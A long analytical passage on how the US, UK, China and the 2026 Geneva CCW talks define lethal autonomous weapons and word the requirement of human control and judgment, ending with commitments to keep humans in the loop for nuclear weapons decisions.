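A 2022 Chinese working paper used essentially the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Because the list gives the basic characteristics of the category, a weapon must have all of them to qualify. China's ban would therefore not cover the loitering munition. It is lethal and perhaps meets the second condition, but its operator can stop it, it attacks only rocket launchers, and it does not learn.

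It is hard to think of a weapon the ban would cover. One that killed indiscriminately would already be illegal under international humanitarian law, and no general would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that kept changing its own behaviour. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

The 2022 paper also described "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which always remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time. If an enemy jams the munition's radio link, it fits neither description, because people can no longer suspend it but it still attacks only rocket launchers and does not learn. Many real weapons would probably fall between the two descriptions, and China has not said what rule applies to them.

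### The definition agreed in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts text on autonomous weapons, adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition in paragraph 25 of the report, which the diplomats call a characterisation. Under this definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together", and the whole must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator intervening. The engagement must also cause loss of life.

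Under sub-paragraph (a), a system meets the definition when people have set only potential targets or their characteristics, but not when the people behind the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Sub-paragraph (b) deals with uses that kill nobody, and (c) allows the wording to be changed later. Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out several understandings of the paragraph, which are recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript.

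**Capability or purpose.** GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's working draft from December, covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage targets. In the final week, Israel preferred to describe components that operate together "to" do these things, while Britain, Canada and others wanted to restore "can". Another proposal was to write "designed to", which Ireland called another loophole, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on August 31. Under that wording, a maker could say it had designed a drone for strikes that an operator approves, yet leave a fully automatic mode in the software.

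The chair's understanding clearly supports Ireland's reading. On that understanding, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and it doesn't matter what a system was designed for or what its primary function is. The group had considered proposals to make those things count and had not adopted them. The American category, by contrast, depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do.

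A definition based on capability may even cover too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", meaning that a component counted only if the weapon could not work without it. A military weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. The new text uses "operating together" instead, which the chair said has the same meaning. EJIL: Talk! questions this, because in a modern network any of several sensors might supply the target. Read literally, the new text could make each of those sensors part of an autonomous weapon, and perhaps subject to the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

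Adding a verb to a definition usually narrows it, because a weapon must then do one more thing to qualify. If a weapon must "identify" a target as well as "select and engage" it, a government could argue that an operator who specified rocket launchers had already done the identifying, so the definition doesn't cover the weapon. The chair put "identify" back into the December draft and added a sub-paragraph saying that a weapon still counts when a person sets the target's parameters. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported in January that a few observers thought this inadequate.

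Sari argues that the verbs matter less than how the operator and machine divide the work, because people define the target profile even for a truly autonomous weapon. The chair recorded no separate understanding of "identify" on September 4, but reached much the same result. A system is covered if people name a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to identify, select and engage.

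Israel, Greece, Japan and South Korea wanted the opening sentence of the definition to mention lethal force. Panama objected that lethality has no basis in humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from attack. Belgium feared that the change would exclude cyber weapons and others that are not inherently lethal, according to the United Nations transcript for September 1. The chair ruled out reading the adopted phrase about loss of life to mean that a weapon counts only when somebody dies. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, including how it can engage targets, so a weapon that can kill is still covered when it destroys an empty truck. A weapon that cannot kill anyone is presumably not covered, as Belgium feared.

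The International Committee of the Red Cross, Bangladesh and several others preferred "group of specific targets" to "specific group of targets". Bangladesh explained that their wording would mean a person had determined each target in the group, whereas a "specific group" might let the system pick individual targets from a broader category. The wording did not change, but the chair's understanding meets part of their concern. Under that understanding, a "specific group" is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the system chooses. The definition therefore covers a munition sent to attack any rocket launcher in a given area, but not one sent to attack six particular launchers on a road.

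The understanding does not address timing. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment gets worse the longer a weapon operates, and Brazil wanted the exclusion to depend also on when and in what circumstances the weapon strikes. Israel replied that the important question is who determines the target, and that a person has already made the critical judgment. China pointed out that weapons set off by their victims have existed since the First World War and that their users cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. A strict rule about timing would therefore cover many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. Both replies have merit, but neither resolves the problem of the scattered tanks, which arises in Geneva as much as in the Pentagon.

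The chair's understandings are useful evidence of what the delegates meant, but they are not in the paragraph itself. Türkiye said for the record that it regards the characterisation as descriptive. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that states agreed in November to continue talks aimed at regulation by 2028, so the wording may well change again.

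### One munition under each definition

| Definition | Does it cover the munition? | Why | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Yes | The operator selects only a class | Senior review, twice |
| UK doctrine, 2011 to 2017 | No | It cannot understand intent | The promise not to develop does not apply |
| UK policy, 2022 | Yes | It identifies, selects and attacks | Human involvement, which may mean setting parameters |
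| China, 2018 and 2022 | No | It can be stopped, attacks one class and does not learn | The proposed ban does not apply |
| Geneva, September 2026 | Yes | It is capable of choosing within a class | The report's non-binding elements apply |

None of the promises in the table forbids the munition outright. The two strictest, a British refusal to develop autonomous weapons and a Chinese ban on their use, are the only two whose definitions exclude the munition.

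### Should the definition be narrow?

The best argument for a narrow definition is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. According to Sari, it has been in service since 1980, more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it, and it searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement. It fits the American definition and almost certainly the Geneva one. A treaty that banned every weapon covered by paragraph 25 would take away many navies' last defence against missiles, and their governments would not sign it. A narrow definition also makes strict rules easier to draft, because negotiators can agree on one without first working out how it would affect every sensor, mine and homing missile in service.

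But a treaty can protect air defences without leaving them out of its definition. The Pentagon calls such guns autonomous and then exempts the supervised ones from senior review. Critics can see that exemption and argue about its limits. A definition that leaves the guns out also leaves out similar weapons, including the loitering munition, and readers may never notice. The Geneva report takes an approach similar to the Pentagon's, restricting systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law instead of banning the whole category. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the characterisation among the report's positive elements but calls the report as a whole watered down.

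A wide definition with graded duties therefore seems better. Its drawback is that states accept a wide definition more readily when it requires little of them, as the British policy of 2022 suggests.

Even the wide definitions leave out software that only recommends targets, and the Pentagon's directive arguably does too. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes this gap in the Geneva draft and gives the systems Israel has reportedly used in Gaza as an example. Suppose such software finds the six launchers, a person clicks to accept them, and the munition then destroys them. None of these definitions would count that as an autonomous weapon, no matter how little the person thought before clicking.

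## How consensus talks in Geneva changed the words on human control

The definition agreed in September 2026 set which weapons the Geneva talks cover. In the same week, the Group of Governmental Experts also had to decide what people must do when they use one, a question Canada and Panama both called the heart of the discussion. Much of the debate was about word order. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, had changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and one delegation after another explained why it could or could not accept the change.

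The two phrases can require different things of an operator once a weapon is in the air. The looser one prevailed largely because the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

### How consensus works

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose parties restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that the latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Under the consensus rule, a proposal passes if none of the 128 parties objects, which Løvold describes as a de facto veto for any state intent on blocking progress.

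The rolling text of the GGE on LAWS opened with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state that objected to one paragraph could therefore hold up all the others, and states could trade a concession on the definition for one on human control.

Late objections carried extra weight because the group's mandate ran out in 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. If a delegation objected in the last week, the others had to accept the objection or end the talks without an agreement. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On the final evening, in den Bosch proposed to "stop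 the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight on its last day. The report is dated September 4, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of September 5.

Using a veto also carries a risk, because if the talks fail outright, the majority can take the subject to a forum where no state has a veto. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive", and Türkiye, which also opposes a binding treaty, wants the talks to stay in the CCW. States that oppose new rules therefore have good reason to keep the talks going and weaken any agreement they produce. States that want new rules have reason to accept a weak text as long as the main arms producers keep taking part. This may be why the Geneva talks produced two weakened agreements in 2026 rather than deadlock.

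### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, a year before states began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. "Meaningful" is about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate", but it requires at least some human control, whereas the "appropriate" level of human judgment could sometimes be close to none. The phrase is still used outside the negotiating text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included it in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal it issued during the November conference.

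In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft and has cited since, according to the Lieber Institute. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully and that people cannot delegate responsibility to machines. The principles use the term "human-machine interaction" instead of "control", the word campaigners wanted. Responsibility also differs from control, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon she cannot stop.

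The group agreed on practical measures sooner than on a term for human control. By 2023 it had concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of a weapon's operations, according to the summary of that year's report in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The rolling text then used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined "control", the campaigners' term, with "judgement", the United States' term, and replaced "meaningful" with a qualifier that sets no minimum standard. Finland told the group that "context-appropriate" was "a necessary caveat" when a text refers to human control, according to a United Nations transcript. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the whole phrase meant, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into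 details* (2025) reported.

The version of December 2025 explained the phrase through five measures that states "should" take:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
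- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The loitering munition that searches a 20-kilometre box for rocket launchers would meet most of these. Its operator has set the area, the time limit and the target type, can call off the strike by radio, and knows that the munition can strike only once. Even the fuller version of the Geneva text did not rule out a weapon that chooses its own target and kills people without anyone approving the strike.

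Human Rights Watch said that how the text characterised human control mattered more than the term it used. In its January *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), it asked the group to ban any weapon that by its nature leaves people without meaningful control, and it would have accepted the rolling text's own phrase as the test. The December draft called for control but did not make clear that a weapon without it was illegal.

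### The American alternative

At the March 2026 session, the United States again argued against any fixed standard of control and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead of "human control". It wanted flexibility, but according to the Lieber Institute, it also worries that focusing too much on technical control over machines can obscure commanders' accountability.

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations thought the new phrase too weak to protect civilians. She links the refusal to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a few weeks earlier. But the United States had already made the same case against fixed control standards in March 2025, so the dispute cannot explain the American position, though it may have hardened the tone.

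In the September debate, Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest account of what "care" leaves out, distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If an enemy jams the munition's radio link, an operator who planned the strike diligently has still taken care but can no longer stop the munition. A duty of control covers both the operator's conduct and whether the weapon would have responded to commands.

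The United States had shifted its position somewhat by then. According to Pakistan, it proposed that people give effect to their judgments "through direct or indirect control", including through measures taken before anyone uses the weapon. So it had accepted the word "control", on condition that all of the control could be exercised before launch.

### Why the order of the words mattered

The word "human" applies to both nouns in "human judgment and control" but only to judgment in "control and human judgment", so the second wording would allow control by something other than a person, such as software that keeps a drone inside a boundary. Delegates understood this difference well, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate, which is machine-generated and may contain small errors in wording.

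Israel supported the swap. Its delegate argued that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept leads readers to think of ongoing human control over a working weapon. Israel wanted the wording to allow for judgment that people exercise earlier, when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to switch it on.

Britain had a different reason. Armed forces control their weapons in many ways, and "human mechanisms of control" are only some of them. A text that focused on one person at one moment could overlook the others, such as the rules for acquiring and deploying weapons. In the British view, judgment must remain human, and measures of control put that judgment into effect.

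Pakistan replied that people take all of these measures, since they draw the boundary, set the time limit and choose the target profile. It said the word "control" alone could suggest that a machine might control itself. Its delegate also wanted "judgment" to come first because people use judgment to determine what the law requires and control to carry it out. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of September 1, likewise asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

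Most delegations that preferred the old word order were willing to give it up. Greece could accept the new one because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada accepted it provided the rest of that sentence stayed. Norway, which called even the old phrase "a major concession", would consider the change if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance.

The argument therefore shifted to the next sentence of the chair's draft, which allowed human beings to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with humanitarian law. Israel wanted to delete the proviso because it might require a human decision for each use, while Canada insisted on keeping it. Norway and Pakistan thought it too weak. Norway read it as suggesting that a determination before activation is always enough,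 and Pakistan warned that the determination could replace control.

In the munition example, the operator checks the area inside the box, concludes that a strike on any launcher there would be lawful, and fires. Forty minutes later, a column of refugees stops beside one of the launchers. On Norway's reading of the proviso, the operator has already complied with the text. Ireland and Norway proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgments while the system operates, and Norway added that this includes reassessment when circumstances change. The operator would then need a way to call off the munition.

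Singapore objected that the wording implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control. If the law calls for a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

Singapore's example is sound, but it does not apply to every autonomous weapon. Far more can change between the decision and the impact when a munition circles for two hours than when an interceptor flies for ten seconds. The draft could have tied the duty to reassess to how long a weapon operates, but China and Israel had already resisted attempts to include timing in the definition.

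The inverted phrase was still in use on the last day, when Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. It was also the order in den Bosch used when he presented the adopted report, which he said contains a requirement of control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them.

### The Red Cross view

The ICRC's position was less strict than the slogan "meaningful human control" may suggest. Its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC regards this requirement as existing law because the rules on attacks require users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

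On this view, the user must know well enough what the munition will do in that box during those two hours, but nobody has to steer it or watch its video. The settings might be enough over empty desert where the only large vehicles are rocket launchers. Using the same munition with the same settings could be unlawful over a town, where a crane truck might resemble a launcher and people live beside the road. Control in this sense depends on the weapon and its surroundings together, which the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" does not capture.

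Since Norway and Pakistan also said that they were not asking for constant direct control, the two camps were closer than their vocabulary suggests. They disagreed more about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Israel, Canada, South Korea and the United States saw the measures as tools from which a state could choose, while the ICRC and Egypt saw them as a minimum. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and that some require only that a user "can" do certain things. The measures also reflect what armed forces already do with existing autonomous weapons. The ICRC argued that diluting them further would make them meaningless.

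The chair's solution was an introductory sentence that called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway found this "quite clever". Pakistan thought that if states could not make the measures mandatory, they should at least not make them optional. The sentence made agreement easier, but it also let each government keep its own reading of the text, and those readings can drift further apart even if the text doesn't change.

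The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can change status more easily than a tank. If it carries soldiers in the morning, it can be a lawful target then and a protected object by the afternoon, and a machine with a stored profile of the bus may not detect the change. The ICRC noted that earlier versions of the rolling text had contained such a limit but the July 2026 draft did not.

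### What the text lost and gained

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Looser |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No mention | Removal |
| Design and development | The rules apply to design, development and use | No mention of design or development | Removal |
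| Governing law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Law applicable in armed conflict | Narrower |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", within their existing obligations | Tighter |
| Definition | Provisional | Adopted by consensus | Gain |

Dropping design and development from the text could matter most in practice. An operator cannot limit a weapon's effects if its engineers gave it no time limit and no way to call it off. Directive 3000.09 is otherwise the more permissive of the two documents, but it applies its requirement for human judgment to design. The Geneva report still covers earlier stages to some extent, because it retains measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, including the legal reviews. But it omits the December draft's explicit statement that designers must take the draft's prohibitions and requirements into account.

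Removing the reference to ethics has a smaller practical effect, because "due regard" for unspecified considerations gives a commander little to follow. It still matters to states that object to machines killing people even when the killing is lawful, because the text no longer requires any further consideration of a weapon that complies with humanitarian law.

Human Rights Watch says the governing law was narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In his summary, the chair, In den Bosch, used the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles a wording that the United States had proposed. Norway thought that wording meant much the same as the old one, because it would still include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. If the chair's summary is exact, the loss is smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests and would mainly affect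 uses outside armed conflict, such as policing.

An early version of the rolling text required a weapon's effects to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for it. The December draft no longer contained that clause, and in January Human Rights Watch asked for its return. It was back by July 2026. The clause was still under revision in the September session, and in a United Nations transcript the chair explains that he had removed "adequate" because delegations found such terminology ambiguous. He had also extended the clause from a weapon's operation to its effects.

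Deleting "adequate" made the demand stricter, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Another United Nations transcript records that Australia wanted the word restored, arguing that a system needs only to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. The final report contains none of the four words. A clause with a modest standard might have had a better chance than one with no stated limit, although Russia and the United States may have opposed any version. Human Rights Watch names both among those that weakened the text.

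This cut also weakens the ICRC's idea of control over effects. Users can anticipate what a weapon will do only if its behaviour is predictable, and the ICRC's August paper had paired the two requirements. According to in den Bosch, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement partly overlaps with what was cut.

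The report still makes real gains. EJIL: Talk! calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because it sets out elements of an instrument by consensus. States that had argued since 2014 over whether autonomous weapons needed any text of their own now agree on a description of the weapons and on a statement that lawful use requires control and human judgment. The United States, which had rejected "human control" six months earlier, did not block the consensus.

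Russia's position shows that a government can support human control in terms that don't require it to change anything it does. A week after the report, the Russian delegate called human control "an important element" in ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, but said that states should decide the forms and methods for themselves. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

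### How Türkiye joined the consensus

A state that dislikes a text can block it, bargain for changes, or accept it and put on record what it takes the words to mean. Türkiye took the last course on September 4, in a statement that the United Nations transcript gives in full. Its delegate praised the text as a significant achievement and then limited it clause by clause:

- The elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any future instrument.
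- Wherever the text has "must", it restates duties that a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so duties that come from that treaty do not bind it.
- "Control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control.
- The rule against weapons changing their own missions leaves room for autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised, including self-protection and navigation.
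- The group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one.

Whether a state has joined Additional Protocol I matters here. Norway bases its case for reassessing an attack on the duty of constant care in Article 57 of that protocol, and the duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36. Like Türkiye, the United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. Parts of it may still bind them as customary law, but Türkiye also declined to treat the report as evidence of what custom requires.

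Türkiye asked the chair to record and publish the statement, and he agreed. Such a statement does not alter the text, and other states need not accept it. But if someone later accuses Türkiye of ignoring the report, it can point to a reading it announced before adoption. This fits well with Hacker's expectation about vague rules with many veto players. Türkiye could not remove words that 127 other states might insist on, so it supplied its own interpretation.

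Türkiye openly stated a view that other governments may hold privately. Israel had argued similarly earlier in the week, and Canada also denied that the listed measures were cumulative duties. In September 2026, governments therefore agreed firmly on the wording but much less on what it requires.

### The mandate of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text in September 2025, and 76 a year later. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also counted 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general.

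Those 76 states had endorsed the drafts under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the final session, before the last round of cuts. Their support for the adopted version is inferred, but the inference is fair because campaigners such as Human Rights Watch still considered that version a sufficient basis for negotiations.

On October 29, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold reports that five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstained. A year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states had voted for a milder resolution, which asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation". But the First Committee decides by majority, and its resolutions do not bind the CCW.

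The Review Conference opened on November 16 with two proposals before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

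European governments were divided. Three belonged to the group of seven, and Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate". In September, Britain spoke of a new mandate that could command broad support but did not call for negotiations. Türkiye opposed a binding treaty.

The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings and that diplomats spent hours overnight on a handful of words. About 100 countries had backed binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. The conference ended with a two-year mandate that does not settle whether the result will be binding.

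The verb also changed. Some countries objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", conference president Julien Thöni told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, quotes the new task as "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

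The attempt to get a treaty mandate collapsed, but the talks as a whole did not. Under the previous mandate, from 2023, the group was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Under the new one, it is to formulate the instrument itself, which is a step forward even if the form is undecided. Thöni expects the work to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

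The verb in the Geneva mandate probably matters less than the noun, "instrument". In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the UN adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas an "instrument" could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and any of the 128 parties can still refuse a protocol.

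The wording on human control could also still change. The September report recommended that the conference endorse its elements "without prejudice" to later discussions, so Norway can propose a duty to reassess again, and the United States can return to "care". Some observers and former military officials have suggested moving to a process outside the CCW. No state would have a veto there, so members could write a stricter standard, probably with "human" in front of "control", but the United States, Russia and Israel could decline to join.

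## How a clause on nuclear weapons was dropped from one text and kept in others

In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the phrase "human control" for autonomous weapons. Two months later the US government promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar statements by Britain, France, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. It lists no statement by Israel or North Korea, the other two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

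These governments agree more on the principle than on the wording, and the wording determines how much of the process they must leave to people.

### The promise of 2022

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

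"Informing" sets the most demanding requirement in both texts. Suppose American satellites detect heat plumes that could be missiles. Software separates the plumes from wildfires and gas flares and estimates where the missiles will land. Officers compare the result with radar and brief the president, while a planning program ranks the possible responses. The president picks one, officers authenticate and send the order, and crews launch. A promise about "informing" covers the steps before the president's choice, starting with the satellite detection, while one about "executing" covers only the order and the launch.

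In January 2021, an American commission on AI had recommended a narrower commitment, in which states would affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This would allow software to do everything up to the president's decision.

"Terminate" is a less obvious addition, because the Geneva drafts treated a weapon's ability to disable itself as a safeguard. The posture review kept a person in charge of stopping nuclear use as well as starting it, perhaps because an enemy could disarm the United States by tricking the software into cancelling an order.

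### How the Political Declaration lost the clause

In February 2023 the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices for other states to endorse. It included the nuclear promise in almost the same words as the joint paper, but with "States should" in place of the three governments' "we will". The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a key proposal.

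No government besides the United States had publicly endorsed the declaration by late October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). Steene and Jenks (2023) report in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the revised version had 32 endorsements when Vice President Harris announced them on November 1. By the following March it had more than 50. Readers can see what changed by comparing the final text with the February wording in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

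| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over critical actions | No mention | Removal |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" | Looser |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" AI with high-consequence uses | "All" is gone, but oversight must be effective | Mixed |
| Development methods | Defence staff can audit them | They must also be transparent to defence staff | Tighter |
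| Automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) | No mention | Training must reduce it | Tighter |

Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. This is plausible, because a government that considers these weapons illegitimate may well hesitate to endorse a rule for using them responsibly. But the explanation is second-hand, since Depp worked at a think tank. Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks, an army legal adviser, went through the final text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the missing clause.

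The removal probably had little effect. Depp concedes that it did not significantly affect American policy, because the posture review still contained the promise. Most of the new signatories had no nuclear weapons, and Britain, which did, had already made the same promise. India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed, so the clause would not have applied to them.

The removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment" attracted less attention. The Pentagon had kept that phrase in its own directive in January 2023, but it was dropped from an American-led declaration before the end of the year. Depp calls the changes other than the nuclear one improvements or very minor, and Steene and Jenks give no reason for this one. Perhaps some governments preferred "human control" and did not want to endorse the American term while the Geneva talks continued. The final declaration does state that it is without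 prejudice to discussions elsewhere.

Judgment still appears in the paragraph on training, under which people should understand military AI well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using it. But the general duty is now only one of care. The United States later proposed the same word in Geneva, where Pakistan objected that care does not guarantee the ability to stop a weapon.

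### Three summits on military AI

The State Department had announced its declaration in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. The summit also produced its own call to action, which asked for continued dialogue and invited states to develop national policies. Fifty-seven governments backed it, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it.

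The nuclear clause returned at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. The *Blueprint for Action* repeated the sentence dropped from the American declaration ten months earlier and called human control in this area "especially crucial". It added that this was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which partly met the objection from 2023. Nearly 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. They included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

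China had backed the call to action in The Hague but did not endorse the Seoul blueprint. The nuclear clause seems unlikely to have been the obstacle, though the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests it was. The blueprint covered military AI in general, and China's president affirmed a similar principle on nuclear weapons two months later.

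Support had shrunk by the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its final document, and that the United States and China did not.

### Narrower promises from Biden, Xi and Congress

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was progress, since Depp had urged Washington that spring to seek such a commitment from China. But the statement covers only the decision and leaves out "informing" and "executing", so it would allow software to produce the warning, recommend the response and carry out the order.

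Congress addressed a different part of the process, the execution of the president's nuclear decisions. The defence act for fiscal 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" at this stage. "Positive" means that somebody has to act, so a system that launched unless an officer objected would violate the principle, even though it would have a human on the loop. However, "should" is weaker than "must", and the principle does not cover the warning or advice that the president receives.

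| Text | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Critical actions | Assumes a human decision | Critical actions |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Critical actions | Assumes a human decision | Critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Not covered by this principle | Assumes a human decision | "Positive human actions" |

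Governments produced the narrower versions without weakening the 2022 text, by restating its promise for a new audience and keeping the part that everyone present could accept. The danger is that officials start to treat the shortest version as the whole promise. For example, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon's policy was to have a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official did not mention the information used to make those decisions.

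### Why nuclear powers did not support the UN resolution

On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote on resolution 80/23 was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. The United States had voted against it in committee.

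The resolution asked for more than these governments had offered, so they could reject it without going back on their own promise. It covered whole systems, including radio links and data networks, while the 2022 paper covered only critical actions. It also made this demand as part of a case for disarmament. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the demand applies "pending" that elimination. Nuclear powers had reason not to endorse that case even if they agreed about AI.

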